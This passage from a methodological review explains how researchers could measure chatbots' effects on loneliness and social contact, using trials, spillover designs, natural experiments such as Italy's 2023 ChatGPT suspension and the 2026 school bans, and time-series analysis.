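Researchers could ask participants at the end what they thought the study was about, to help judge whether expectations affected the results. They could also tell a random half of participants that the trial is about productivity and the other half that it is about social life. If loneliness fell equally in both halves, expectations would be a poor explanation for the drop.

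### People who would stop for $40 a week

Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked American users in March 2026 whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. They estimated that half would have agreed for about $11, but 12% refused even $500. Frequent users wanted more money than infrequent ones. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* repeated the survey on Prolific in July 2026 and found that the average amount users wanted had fallen slightly since March.

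The AI trial paid about $170 a month, which was generous for a typical user. Many of the people most attached to AI would still have turned it down, and giving up AI could affect them quite differently. A man who talks to ChatGPT every night because he has nobody to call might refuse the money, and if he accepted it, he might well become lonelier.

People can also choose a convenient time to take part. One of the Korean participants told Oh and colleagues that she wouldn't have joined if she'd had a coding assignment that week. The American result therefore applies to regular users who felt able to go without AI for two weeks.

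### How a trial planned for 0.3 SD could find 0.10

Zhao and colleagues chose their sample size to detect an effect of at least 0.3 SD, assuming that a fifth of participants would drop out. Repeated measurement explains much of how they could find a significant effect a third of that size, which would otherwise look more suspicious.

One loneliness score is partly a record of how someone happened to feel that day. Averaging several scores removes some of this noise, which adds to the precision gained by adjusting for the first survey. If scores from any two surveys have the same correlation, r, the standard error is

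√(2/n) × √((1 + (k − 1) × r) ÷ k − r²) SD

where n is the number of people in each group and k is the number of surveys after the break begins. The table uses 250 people per group and a correlation of 0.8.

| What the researchers compare | Standard error (SD) | Smallest effect they would usually find (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Final scores only | 0.089 | 0.25 |
| Final scores, adjusted for the first survey | 0.054 | 0.15 |
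| Average of four surveys, adjusted for the first | 0.041 | 0.11 |

Averaging over four surveys also has a drawback, because one of them comes just three days into the break, when friendships have hardly had time to change.

The trial's actual precision can be calculated from its p-value, using a method from *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014). A p-value of 0.03 means the estimate is about 2.17 standard errors from zero, so the standard error is 0.10 ÷ 2.17 = 0.046 SD. The trial would usually have detected an effect of 0.13 SD or more, and its 95% confidence interval is a fall of about 0.01 to 0.19 SD.

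Some risk of exaggeration remains, as in the sycophancy trial. With this standard error, only estimates of at least 0.09 SD are significant. If the true effect were 0.05 SD, about one trial in five would produce a significant estimate, and those estimates would average 0.12 SD, more than twice the true effect. If the true effect were 0.10 SD, the significant estimates would average about 0.13 SD. Van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, proved that this overestimate always grows as a study's chance of finding the effect falls.

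*Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that such calculations don't help anyone interpret a finished study. Their results do depend on a guess about the real effect. But even without them, the confidence interval allows for an effect much smaller than 0.10 SD, and a reader who heard about this trial because its result was significant should expect the next trial to find a smaller effect.

Two details add to the uncertainty. Loneliness was one of four primary outcomes, and a p-value of 0.03 is above the 0.0125 threshold that a strict correction for four tests would set. The researchers also changed their main analysis after registering a plan to compare only the first and last surveys. They report that the planned method, with weights for dropout, gave effects of similar size, but those effects might not be statistically significant. With the standard error in the second row of the table,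 an effect of 0.10 SD would have a p-value of about 0.06.

The trial is still the best evidence on what everyday AI use does to established users. The rise in face-to-face contact makes the fall in loneliness more believable, although both are self-reported. Stopping is more likely to have a modest benefit than none, but the estimate of 0.10 SD is probably somewhat too high.

### A stronger trial

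The most useful change would be a better comparison group. Researchers could pay one group $80 to give up AI for 14 days and the other $80 to give up something else, such as online shopping. Both groups would then have the same reason to stay, and both might expect to benefit. Paying separately for the last survey, whether or not people had kept to the rules, would reduce dropout further. Researchers could also offer a random sample of the dropouts much more money to answer a few questions that directly measure how lonely they were.

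With the same surveys and the correlation assumed above, detecting an effect of 0.05 SD would take about 1,300 people per group at the end, or about 3,300 at the start. Blocking AI apps on phones as well as in browsers would prevent most hidden use. Randomly varying the payment offered would show whether people who stop using chatbots for $20 a week react differently from those who stop only for $100.

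After two weeks, the researchers could ask a random half of the AI group to stay off AI for another two months. This would test whether the benefit grows as people get used to asking each other for help, or fades once the novelty wears off and the postponed work is due. Another group could give up AI only for personal matters, and another only for practical ones. If most of the benefit came from giving up practical uses, that would be strong evidence that the small favors matter.

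Researchers could compare stopping with starting by running a second trial at the same time among people who rarely use AI, giving a random half free access and some training. They would need to use the same surveys in both trials and run the second for as long as possible, since the habits that a break interrupts took months or years to form.

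## Spillovers and natural experiments across whole communities

Every trial described so far assigned individuals to use a chatbot or to give one up, and then questioned only them. They therefore miss people who lose contact with others without using a chatbot themselves, such as a mother whose son now asks a chatbot how to roast a chicken instead of calling her.

Something similar may already have happened to programmers. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) cites two studies which found that activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, fell after ChatGPT's release. Even programmers who have never used ChatGPT now have fewer people there to ask or help.

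### When one person's chatbot affects another

A randomized comparison normally assumes that one person's assignment doesn't affect anyone else's outcome, which statisticians call "no interference". Social contact is especially likely to violate this assumption, because every conversation involves at least two people.

In a hypothetical experiment, 100 pairs of sisters phone each other six times a week. Researchers give a chatbot to one sister in each pair, chosen by coin toss. She stops calling to ask about recipes and train times, so the two now talk four times a week. The researchers find no difference between the women with a chatbot and the women without one, because both groups have four calls a week, even though all 200 women have lost a third of their calls.

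Spillovers also affect studies of language. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) compared how often people said words that ChatGPT favors with how often they said other words, before and after ChatGPT's release. The comparison fails if ChatGPT also changed how people use the other words, so the researchers left out the words closest in meaning to the favored ones. A chatbot trial can similarly use a comparison group of people who rarely talk to anyone in the chatbot group.

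Zhao and colleagues recruited strangers online from all over the United States, so the participants who gave up AI were unlikely to affect the comparison group. That made the comparison fair, but the trial didn't count the extra conversation a friend had when a participant called for advice. If everyone gave up AI together, the effect on contact could be about twice as large. It could also be smaller, if having more work to do left people with less patience for each other's questions.

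### Randomizing whole groups

Researchers can capture spillovers by randomizing whole groups of people who mostly deal with one another, such as school classes, workplaces or towns. In a cluster trial, everyone in some groups gets a chatbot and nobody in the others does. The difference between the group averages includes the effects that members have on each other.

A cluster trial measures the total effect but not how much of it comes from other people's use. Researchers can estimate that part with a randomized saturation design. They assign each group a share, say 25% or 75%, then randomly choose that share of its members to get a chatbot. *Optimizing Randomized and Deterministic Saturation Designs under Interference* (2022) calls this design a compromise between randomizing individuals and randomizing whole groups.

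In a hypothetical set of dormitories, each student normally has ten conversations a week, five asking a neighbor for help and five answering a neighbor's request. Students with a chatbot ask a neighbor for help only once a week.

| Share of students with a chatbot | Weekly conversations, students with one | Weekly conversations, students without one | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 10 | 10 |
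| 25% | 5 | 9 | 8 |
| 50% | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| 75% | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 100% | 2 | – | 2 |

An ordinary trial inside any one of these dormitories would show that students with a chatbot have four fewer conversations a week than students without one. But when everyone has a chatbot, each student loses eight: four requests they would have made and four they would have received. Comparing students without a chatbot across dormitories shows the loss of received requests, which the ordinary trial misses. These students have nine conversations a week where a quarter of their neighbors use a chatbot, and seven where three-quarters do.

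*Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs* (Liu and Shaikh, 2026) develops statistical tests for this comparison, including one that works with few groups. Trying several shares is useful because real spillovers may not grow as evenly as those in the table. For example, a common room might stay lively until half the students stop coming, then empty within a month.

Education researchers used a related two-stage design to test a campaign against school absences in Philadelphia. They first randomized households and then chose one child in each treated household. *Analyzing two-stage experiments in the presence of interference* (2016) found convincing evidence that the campaign also affected the chosen children's siblings.

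Group trials need more people, because 25 classmates have more in common than 25 strangers and so provide less information. The required sample grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ICC

where m is the number of people in each group and ICC, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in loneliness that lies between groups. With 25 pupils in a class and an ICC of 0.05, the factor is 1 + 24 × 0.05 = 2.2. Detecting an effect of 0.10 SD would then take about 3,450 pupils, or 138 classes, on each side, compared with almost 1,600 people in an ordinary trial.

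Friendships between classes also complicate the comparison, because pupils in the comparison classes may lose contact with friends who have a chatbot. Randomizing whole schools or towns instead of classes reduces this spillover but leaves fewer groups to randomize.

No published trial appears to have used either design to study chatbots and loneliness. The easiest way to run one would be to pay people to stop using chatbots. Researchers could recruit 150 workplace teams, pay none, half or all of the members of each team to give up AI for a month, and ask those who kept it how many people had come to them for help. If requests rose with the share of colleagues who had stopped, it would mean that people were again asking each other for small favors.

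### Comparing changes between places

Governments and companies sometimes change access to a chatbot for a whole community at once. If the timing had nothing to do with people's social lives, researchers can treat the change as a natural experiment. On March 31, 2023, for example, OpenAI disabled ChatGPT in Italy after the country's data protection authority objected to how the company handled personal data. OpenAI restored access on April 28.

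A difference-in-differences analysis compares the change in Italy with the change somewhere else. The invented figures below show how many evenings a week the average adult spent with friends.

| | March 2023 | April 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy (ChatGPT suspended in April) | 1.50 | 1.70 | +0.20 |
| France (ChatGPT available) | 1.30 | 1.45 | +0.15 |
| Difference | 0.20 | 0.25 | +0.05 |

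Comparing the two countries in April would suggest an effect of 0.25 evenings, but Italians already went out more in March. Comparing Italy with its own past would suggest 0.20, but people in both countries go out more in spring. Subtracting the French change from the Italian one removes both problems and leaves 0.05.

The calculation depends on the parallel-trends assumption that, without the suspension, evenings out would have risen as much in Italy as in France. Researchers can check whether evenings out followed similar trends in both countries in earlier months, but they can't observe what Italians would have done that April with ChatGPT.

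The assumption can fail for ordinary reasons. April 25 is a public holiday in Italy but not in France. If the holiday led one Italian in five to spend an extra evening with friends, the average over the four weeks would rise by 0.2 ÷ 4 = 0.05 evenings a week, which is the whole apparent effect. Portugal has a public holiday on the same day, so it would be a better comparison in this respect. Using several comparison countries and checking the same weeks in other years would also help.

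A staggered launch allows the same calculation. Change.org, a petition website, gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI writing tool 11 weeks before it gave one to Australians. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) compared petitions from those countries over that period. The researchers counted everyone with access as treated, whether or not they used the tool, as in an intention-to-treat analysis. Economists have used Facebook's gradual spread across US colleges in a similar way. Chatbot companies could help by telling researchers in advance when a new feature, such as a more personal voice, will reach each country.

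### Italy's suspension and Character.AI's age limit

Everyone in Italy lost official access to ChatGPT for four weeks, which gave researchers a natural experiment. *Beyond Code* (2025) compared Italian programmers with programmers in France and Portugal, but it measured their work rather than their social behavior. The suspension was also incomplete, because GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that uses OpenAI's technology, remained available, according to *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that output fell sharply but soon recovered, apparently because Italians got around the block.

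No published study appears to have used Italy's 2023 suspension of ChatGPT to measure loneliness, contact with friends or trust, and it is probably too late to do a useful one. Few people relied on ChatGPT for company or everyday advice in early 2023. If a tenth of Italians used it regularly and losing it changed their loneliness by 0.10 SD, the national average would have changed by 0.01 SD. Detecting that would take separate samples of more than 300,000 people in each country compared, both before and during the suspension.

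Character.AI's restrictions affected a group much more likely to use chatbots socially. In October 2025, the company said it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters by November 25 and limit them to two hours a day until then (Fortune, 2025). It announced no end date for the restriction.

Researchers could compare Character.AI users aged 16 and 17 with those aged 18 and 19, before and after the restriction on under-18s. The older teenagers differ in many ways, and some have just left home, but a difference-in-differences analysis assumes only that the gap between the age groups would have stayed the same without the restriction. The design would work best among people close to their eighteenth birthday.

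The main difficulty is knowing who really lost access. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) describes Character.AI's age rules as weakly enforced, and young people could evade them by signing up with a false age. The company promised better age checks along with the restriction, but teenagers could still move to another chatbot. If half of the teenagers covered by the restriction evaded it or switched, and this left them unaffected, the measured effect would be half the effect on those who stopped. Surveys would need to cover all chatbots and include answers from before November 2025.

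### The school bans of 2026

In September 2026, New York City's public schools began a one-year pause on student use of AI through eighth grade. The pause covers about 600,000 children, or two-thirds of the city's students (Gould, 2026, *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade*). Los Angeles announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI on school devices for all of its estimated 378,000 students (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*). Software now blocks the tools on students' laptops and tablets in Los Angeles (Dale, 2026, *LAUSD students barred from AI use*).

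These bans are especially useful because whole classes lose access together. If a child who can't ask a chatbot during a lesson asks a classmate instead, both children gain a conversation, and a survey of the class would record the gain for both.

Researchers could compare New York's eighth graders with its ninth graders, who may still use some approved tools. Ninth graders have just started high school and are making new friends, so the researchers would also need to know how much the two grades differed in earlier years. As a second test, they could compare Los Angeles students with students in neighboring districts that still allow AI.

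However, both cities restricted other technology at about the same time. New York limited laptop use from third through eighth grade, and Los Angeles tightened its screen-time rules earlier in the summer. If eighth graders talk to each other more this year, the reason could be fewer laptops rather than less AI. The right comparison would be with districts that limited screens but not AI.

The bans also apply only at school. Ross (2026) points out in *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean* that students can still use ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude on their own devices. They can also keep talking to Character.AI at home, so the bans are a poor test of the effects of companion chatbots. They are a better test of whether children ask each other for help more when schools ban chatbots, though no results on any social outcome appear to have been published yet. New York City surveys its students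 from sixth grade up every year and could add a question about this in the spring.

Earlier school bans were shorter. Los Angeles blocked ChatGPT in December 2022 and New York in January 2023. Several other districts followed, but by May New York's schools chancellor had embraced ChatGPT. The different dates would suit a difference-in-differences analysis, but hardly any children had formed habits around ChatGPT by then.

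### Outages and lost companions

An outage cuts off every user of a product, usually for minutes or hours. Because nobody chooses when an outage happens, researchers can compare the affected hours with the same hours on other days. *Characterizing and Improving the Reliability of Broadband Internet Access* (2017) used unplanned connection problems in this way to study how households use the internet. No similar study of chatbots and social contact appears to exist.

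Outages are too short to change how lonely people usually are, but they could directly test whether chatbots displace contact with other people. If ChatGPT fails at 8 p.m. and its users send more messages to friends over the next hour than on other evenings, they were probably using it for things they would otherwise ask a person. Researchers would need volunteers who had already agreed to share the times of their calls and messages. Outages that also take down messaging apps would be useless.

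When a company withdraws or alters a model, people lose a particular companion, often for good. OpenAI switched ChatGPT's default model from GPT-4o to GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored GPT-4o to paying users for a time after protests, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026). Researchers could compare paying users with those who didn't get it back, but people who pay may be more attached to the model. And because everyone still had a chatbot to talk to, the comparison would measure the effect of losing GPT-4o, not of losing ChatGPT.

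Replika's removal of erotic role-play in February 2023 is the best-studied case. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) treated it as a natural experiment on mourning and mental health. The share of Replika forum posts about mental health rose fivefold, but only from 0.13% to 0.65%, according to *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026).

In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) come closest to using such events to measure a social outcome. They analyzed 19 shutdowns, restrictions and updates, including changes to Character.AI and ChatGPT. They collected 7.1 million posts and comments from Reddit forums about the products, written from 90 days before each event to 14 days after it. They used software to flag those that expressed loneliness or distress, then compared what people wrote after each event with what the earlier trend predicted, adjusting for changes in forums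 about films, mental health and Alexa.

After an average event, the odds of a post expressing anxiety rose by about 10%, and the odds of one expressing stress by about 6%. Do and colleagues found no clear average rise in loneliness. But the odds of a post expressing loneliness rose 35% more after events that removed or severely restricted a way of relating to the companion than after other events. They also rose 49% more when the company offered no help with the change, such as a way to save old conversations, although that difference shrank by about 4% a day.

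These figures probably overstate how much such changes usually upset people, because Do and colleagues included an event only if users lost access completely or had a documented negative reaction. The mix of people posting may also change. If contented users stay quiet after a shutdown while upset ones write more, the share of posts expressing loneliness rises even if nobody has become lonelier.

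Someone who grieves for a lost AI companion may have been less lonely with it, or may have given up friends for it and now have neither. Reddit posts from the two weeks after the loss can't distinguish between these possibilities. Surveys could, if they measured users' contact with friends before they started using the companion, while they used it, and a year after they lost it.

### Using old browsing habits to predict who adopts ChatGPT

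When there is no ban or staggered launch to study, researchers can look for an instrument, something that makes some people more likely than others to use a chatbot but affects the outcome in no other way. Blank and colleagues used households' browsing habits from 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, as their instrument.

The data came from Comscore, which records browsing on the home computers of more than 200,000 US households. The researchers used a language model to list five main activities for each website and score the site by how many of them ChatGPT could help with. Wikipedia and the study site Quizlet scored five, while Facebook, Twitch and Netflix scored zero. A household's exposure was the share of its 2021 browsing time spent on sites that scored four or five. By the end of 2024, 20% of the most exposed third of households had used ChatGPT on a home computer, compared with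 12% of the least exposed third.

Blank and colleagues then compared browsing in 2022 and 2024 among 42,886 households. For each one-unit increase in exposure, measured on a logarithmic scale, ChatGPT use rose by 1.9 percentage points and leisure browsing by about 2.9%. If exposure affects leisure only through ChatGPT, the additional users must account for the whole increase:

effect of using ChatGPT = 0.029 ÷ 0.019 ≈ 1.5

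This result is also on a logarithmic scale, and means that adopting ChatGPT multiplied leisure browsing by about 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.1 to 18. An effect near the bottom of that range is believable, but a typical household surely didn't quadruple its leisure browsing because of ChatGPT. The estimate may be high because the data don't include phones. If exposure also led many people to use ChatGPT on their phones, the calculation attributes the whole increase to too few users.

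Blank and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT speeds up online chores and so frees time for leisure. But they found almost no change in time spent on productive websites, while total browsing increased. The extra leisure browsing must therefore have replaced something away from the home computer. That could be television, sleep, phone use or an evening with friends, so the study can't show whether people saw more or less of each other. The share of browsing spent on games rose, while the shares spent on social media and communication sites didn't change significantly.

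Using the same instrument to study loneliness would be risky, because the browsing habits it is based on could affect social life in ways that don't involve ChatGPT. The least exposed sites include Facebook, so exposure partly measures how people socialized online in 2021. Blank and colleagues adjusted for the mix of website types, which helps. But Reddit scored four out of five, so among people who spent equal time on social sites, those who preferred strangers on Reddit to friends on Facebook would still count as more exposed. Their social lives might have developed differently even without ChatGPT.

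Children growing up could also link a family's browsing in 2021 to how its members feel in 2024. A family with a 16-year-old daughter in 2021 probably spent many hours on homework sites. By 2024 she may have left for college, and her parents may miss her. Blank and colleagues compared households with similar incomes, in the same metropolitan area and with a head of about the same age, but the children in those households could still differ in age. They found no difference in browsing trends during the year before ChatGPT's release, which is reassuring about browsing but wouldn't reveal a daughter who left later, in 2023.

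Researchers could check for such paths with a placebo test, which works like the negative-control outcomes described earlier. They could calculate exposure from browsing in 2016 and see whether it predicted changes in loneliness between 2017 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed.

Even if the instrument passed, it would be too weak, because households with 1 SD more exposure were only 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT. If using ChatGPT made people 0.10 SD lonelier, that extra exposure would raise average loneliness by 0.0025 SD, and detecting this would take about 1.25 million households.

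A randomly assigned offer would be a much stronger instrument. Researchers could give a random half of a large panel a free chatbot subscription and some training. Old habits and growing children then couldn't explain a difference between the two halves. If the offer led 30 more people in every 100 to use a chatbot, about 35,000 people would be enough to detect the same effect. Making the offer to whole towns would require even more people, but the results would also include the effect on users' friends.

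## Looking for a change in national trends

National figures on loneliness or time with friends include any effects chatbots have on users' friends and relatives, even those who never use a chatbot. Nearly every experiment misses these effects. But the figures also include the effects of everything else that has changed in the country. Researchers have to detect a change that may be small, then work out what caused it.

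### From an effect on users to the size of a survey

Suppose half of adults use chatbots regularly and become 0.10 SD lonelier as a result, while nobody else changes. That effect is about as large as the fall in loneliness that Zhao and colleagues found when people gave up AI. Half is, if anything, low for the United States. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that in May 2026, 65% of American adults said they had used a large language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025.

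1. Half of adults move by 0.10 SD and the other half by nothing, so the average rises by 0.05 SD.
2. Say that 20% of adults were above a loneliness cutoff to begin with. On a bell curve, that cutoff is 0.84 SD above the average. After the shift it is only 0.79 SD above the new average, and about 21.4% of adults are beyond it.
3. Researchers who survey different people before and after will find this rise 80% of the time if it is 2.8 times its standard error, as in the trials described earlier. The number of people they need in each survey is therefore 2.8² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.214 × 0.786) ÷ 0.014², or roughly 13,000.

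In a country with 260 million adults, 1.4 percentage points is about 3.6 million people, so the change would matter, but most surveys are too small to detect it. Gallup based its loneliness figure for late summer 2024 on 6,289 adults, and two surveys of that size would reliably detect only changes of about 2 points or more. The loneliness rate had also risen 2 points in a single quarter, so its ordinary fluctuations may be larger than the effect researchers are looking for.

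Comparing average scores instead of the share above a cutoff would reduce the requirement to about 6,300 people per survey, because a cutoff discards most of the information in each answer. Interviewing the same people twice would reduce it further, to about 1,900, if their two scores had a correlation of 0.7. Weighting would increase the requirement, from 13,000 to 19,500 if it raised the variance of the estimates by half.

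### What diaries, service records and marriage registers count

Time-use diaries measure behavior rather than feelings. Interviewers for the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026) telephoned about 6,100 people in 2025 and asked each to recount the previous day, activity by activity.

But the diaries record only one main activity at a time. An hour of talk over dinner counts as eating, and an hour with Replika would probably count as leisure computer use, along with video games and social media. For most activities, interviewers also ask who else was present. Americans spent 6.8 of their 15 waking hours alone in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Waking hours spent alone or with others, by selected characteristics*.

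The survey's averages are also noisy because each person reports only one day. On a given day, 30% of people socialize, for about two hours each, and the rest record none. If diary times have a standard deviation of about 80 minutes, as this pattern roughly implies, the survey would usually miss a change of less than 4 minutes between two years. The average is only 35 minutes, so the survey could miss a 10% fall.

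Helplines and therapists record every call and appointment, so their data doesn't rely on people's memories. But these records count the help people received, which depends on supply as well as demand. Suppose 1,000 people in a city want to see a therapist each month and the therapists have room for 800. If chatbots lead 100 of those people not to seek therapy, the therapists will still see 800 people, and only the waiting list will shrink. Researchers should therefore ask for waiting lists, unanswered calls and the number of first-time callers as well as total calls and appointments.

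A rise or fall in service use is also hard to interpret. Helpline calls might fall because people feel better or because they now tell ChatGPT instead, or rise because chatbots refer people to helplines. The University of Michigan reported that an earlier round of the Healthy Minds Study, a large survey of American students, found fewer symptoms of depression and anxiety but more students receiving care. Someone with only the clinics' records might have concluded that students were getting worse. Helplines could learn more by asking callers whether they had already discussed the problem with a chatbot and whether it had suggested calling.

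New services can also change national trends. The United States introduced 988, a three-digit number for its suicide and crisis line, in July 2022. A rise in calls over the following year would coincide with ChatGPT's release but could easily be due to the shorter number.

Marriage registers are close to complete, so sampling error hardly matters. Researchers have used them to study policies with a definite start. *The impact of assisted reproductive technology treatment coverage*, for example, looked for a break in marriages, pregnancies and births. Chatbots are harder to study this way because of the long delay between meeting and marrying, and because the pandemic disrupted the trend. Many couples postponed their weddings in 2020 and married in 2021 or 2022, so the number of weddings would probably have dropped back afterwards even without ChatGPT.

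### Declines that began before chatbots

The amount people talk was falling long before they could use AI chatbots. The psychologists Valeria Pfeifer and Matthias Mehl pooled 22 studies from 2005 to 2019 in which a device recorded short samples of sound from the daily lives of about 2,200 people. Mehl says in an interview by Rajalakshmi (2026), *Are we talking less?*, that the number of words people spoke per day fell by 338 each year. The fall was steeper among people under 25 (452 words) than among older people (314).

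Mehl describes this as a drop from around 16,000 words a day to around 12,700. But a decline of 338 words a year over 14 years comes to about 4,700, which would leave people at roughly 11,300. The 12,700 figure seems to be the average across all 22 studies rather than the level in 2019.

If the same trend continued, a researcher who measured speech in 2019 and again in 2026 would find people saying almost 2,400 fewer words a day. Chatbots would appear to have caused the drop, even though they had no effect.

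Pfeifer says in UMKC's *Are We Talking Less Than We Used To?* that the study can't determine what caused the earlier decline. The original researchers were studying breast cancer, divorce, meditation and other subjects, so participants had no reason to talk more or less to suit a theory about speech. But the trend comes from comparing 22 quite different groups of people, and some of it could be due to later studies happening to recruit quieter people.

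Mehl suspects that part of the loss is in small exchanges, such as asking a stranger for directions. People began using phone maps for directions years before they could ask ChatGPT for recipes. Researchers would therefore need to compare any national decline in small favors after 2022 with the decline already under way.

Other trends show why the choice of starting year matters so much. The socializing figures below come from time-use diaries. The middle one is from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Time spent in leisure and sports activities, 2022* (2023). The figures for adults come from Gallup's *U.S. Depression Rate Remains Elevated*, and those for students come from Boston University's *Severe Depression, Anxiety, Suicidal Thoughts Continue to Decrease Among College Students* (2025).

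| Measure in the United States | 2015 | Around ChatGPT's release | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent socializing per day | 41 minutes | 34 minutes (2022) | 35 minutes (2025) |
| Adults who have depression or are in treatment for it | About 10% | 19.2% (mid-2023) | 19.1% (early 2026) |
| College students with severe depression | – | 23% (2022) | 18% (2025) |

Comparing two years of national data doesn't show whether chatbots caused a change, and the choice of years can reverse their apparent effect. Socializing fell and depression nearly doubled between 2015 and the latest year, but severe depression among students fell by a fifth between 2022 and 2025. The fall in socializing ended before most people had heard of ChatGPT, and the sharp rise in adult depression began in 2019.

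The flat trend in socializing since 2022 doesn't rule out an effect from chatbots either, because they could have held back a recovery from the pandemic. Men spent 37 minutes a day socializing in 2019 and women 40, compared with 30 and 37 in 2022, according to The Spokesman-Review, and there has been little recovery since. Remote work could also have held it back. The share of employed people who did some work at home on the days they worked nearly doubled to 42% in 2020, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported, and it was still 35% in 2025. *Americans of all ages are spending less time socializing* (Pandey, 2026) also lists smartphones, food delivery, bigger televisions and the closing of cafés, libraries and churches as possible causes.

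Surveys also change. If people are 4 percentage points more likely to admit to loneliness on a web form than to an interviewer, moving 35% of the interviews from the telephone to the web raises the reported rate by 1.4 points, which equals the whole effect in the example above. The Healthy Minds Study drew on about 200 universities in one round and 135 in the next, so some of the change between rounds may reflect which universities took part. The time-use survey has no diaries for six weeks of autumn 2025 because a government shutdown stopped the interviews. Agencies that change a method should run the old and new versions side by side for at least one round, so researchers can measure the difference and subtract it.

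### Interrupted time series

An interrupted time series is the standard way to test whether a trend changed at a particular moment. Researchers use the measurements before an event to project what would have happened without it, then compare the projection with what happened. *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016) explains the method using Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on January 10, 2005. The outcome it measures is the monthly number of hospital admissions for heart attacks and similar emergencies.

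1. Check that the event has a clear start and that the outcome should respond quickly, or after a known delay. Heart attacks qualify because the acute effects of smoke fade soon after exposure ends. Lung cancer wouldn't.
2. Decide in advance what an effect would look like, such as a sudden jump, a change in slope, or both. Researchers who choose the shape after seeing the data are more likely to mistake chance for an effect.
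3. Plot the series, looking for seasons, outliers and bends in the earlier trend.
4. Fit the equation below.
5. Correct for seasons and for the tendency of neighboring months to resemble each other, which can make the result look more certain than it is.
6. Look for other events at the same time, and repeat the analysis on an outcome or a place that the event shouldn't have affected.

The usual equation is

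outcome = a + b × months since the series began + c × after + d × months since the event + error

where "after" is 0 before the event and 1 from then on. The first two terms describe the old trend, c is the jump and d is the change in slope. For the smoking ban, the researchers assumed a jump and no change in slope. Admissions fell by 11%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 14%. Lopez Bernal and colleagues point out that Italian hospitals had been phasing in a new blood test for heart damage since 2000, which might also have affected the count.

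Chatbots fail the first step because, although ChatGPT has an exact release date, people took it up over years, and its effect on their friendships would take longer still. *Optimized segmented regression models for the transition period of intervention effects* explains that classic segmented regression assumes an immediate effect at a fixed point. Researchers can give the phase-in period its own segment or leave those months out, as *The use of segmented regression in analysing interrupted time series studies* describes. Both remedies need data from after the phase-in ends, but the phase-in of chatbots has lasted four years and is still going on.

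A gradual change is also hard to detect. Suppose the share of adults using chatbots rises steadily from zero to half over 40 months, and this raises the share of lonely people by 1.4 points, or 0.035 points a month. In a survey of 1,000 people a month, chance alone typically moves the result by about 1.3 points. With 40 months of data on each side of the release, the analysis would usually detect a change in slope only if it were at least 0.07 points a month, twice the change in this example.

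Detecting the true change would take almost 4,000 interviews a month, or more than 300,000 in total. This is far more than two surveys of 13,000, because researchers must now estimate the old trend as well as the new one. The calculation also assumes that loneliness followed a straight line before ChatGPT, but the 40 months before its release began in the summer of 2019, so most of them fell during the pandemic.

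Because there is no obvious date for a break in the trend, researchers may test several, such as the releases of ChatGPT, GPT-4, GPT-4o and a more natural voice. Each extra test raises the risk of finding a false break.

### Questions that people stopped asking online

Online forums record every question as it arrives, so their data can show a sudden change that a yearly survey would blur. The clearest case is Stack Overflow, the programmers' help site. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) found that weekly posts fell by around 20,000 in the six months after ChatGPT's release. The researchers compared the site with four platforms that ChatGPT was less likely to affect, and Stack Overflow's posting trend clearly diverged from theirs.

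*The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) found that basic questions fell from about 33% of Stack Overflow questions before ChatGPT's release to 6.7% three years later. The intermediate share fell from 53% to 35%, so the advanced share rose from about 13% to 58%. Even if the total number of questions had fallen by only a quarter, the number of basic questions would have dropped by 85%. Chatbots can answer basic questions most easily, so this pattern fits displacement much better than it fits a general loss of interest in the site.

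*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) found a different pattern. It compared 26 communities where people ask for practical advice, on matters such as law, money and health, with 90 hobby communities. To remove seasonal swings, it compared December 2022 to May 2023 with the same months a year earlier. Posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby ones, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 3.4% to a rise of about 14%.

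Their best idea was to repeat the whole analysis at 66 earlier dates, when ChatGPT didn't exist and the true effect had to be zero. In communities where people ask questions out of curiosity, such as "explain like I'm five", posts fell by 18.3% after ChatGPT's release (p = 0.002). The same analysis gave an average fall of about 18% at the earlier dates, so the communities had already been shrinking at that rate for years. Without this check, the fall after ChatGPT's release would have looked like strong evidence that people were asking ChatGPT instead.

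Ibrahim and Zaki suggest that this kind of drift could account for the declines other researchers have reported. Their explanation is persuasive for Reddit but less so for Stack Overflow, because drift between Reddit communities doesn't show how Stack Overflow was drifting, and the sharp change in Stack Overflow's mix of questions still needs an explanation.

Their claim to have ruled out any fall larger than 3.4% is also a little strong. At the 66 earlier dates, the estimates for the advice communities ranged from a fall of about 12% to a rise of about 10%. If the communities were drifting upward in early 2023, the estimate could have missed a real fall of several percent. Most people also hadn't started using chatbots by then. In 2024–25, posts in the advice communities were 24% higher than in 2021–22 relative to the hobby communities, but by then Google had signed a licensing deal with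 Reddit and begun putting AI summaries above its search results.

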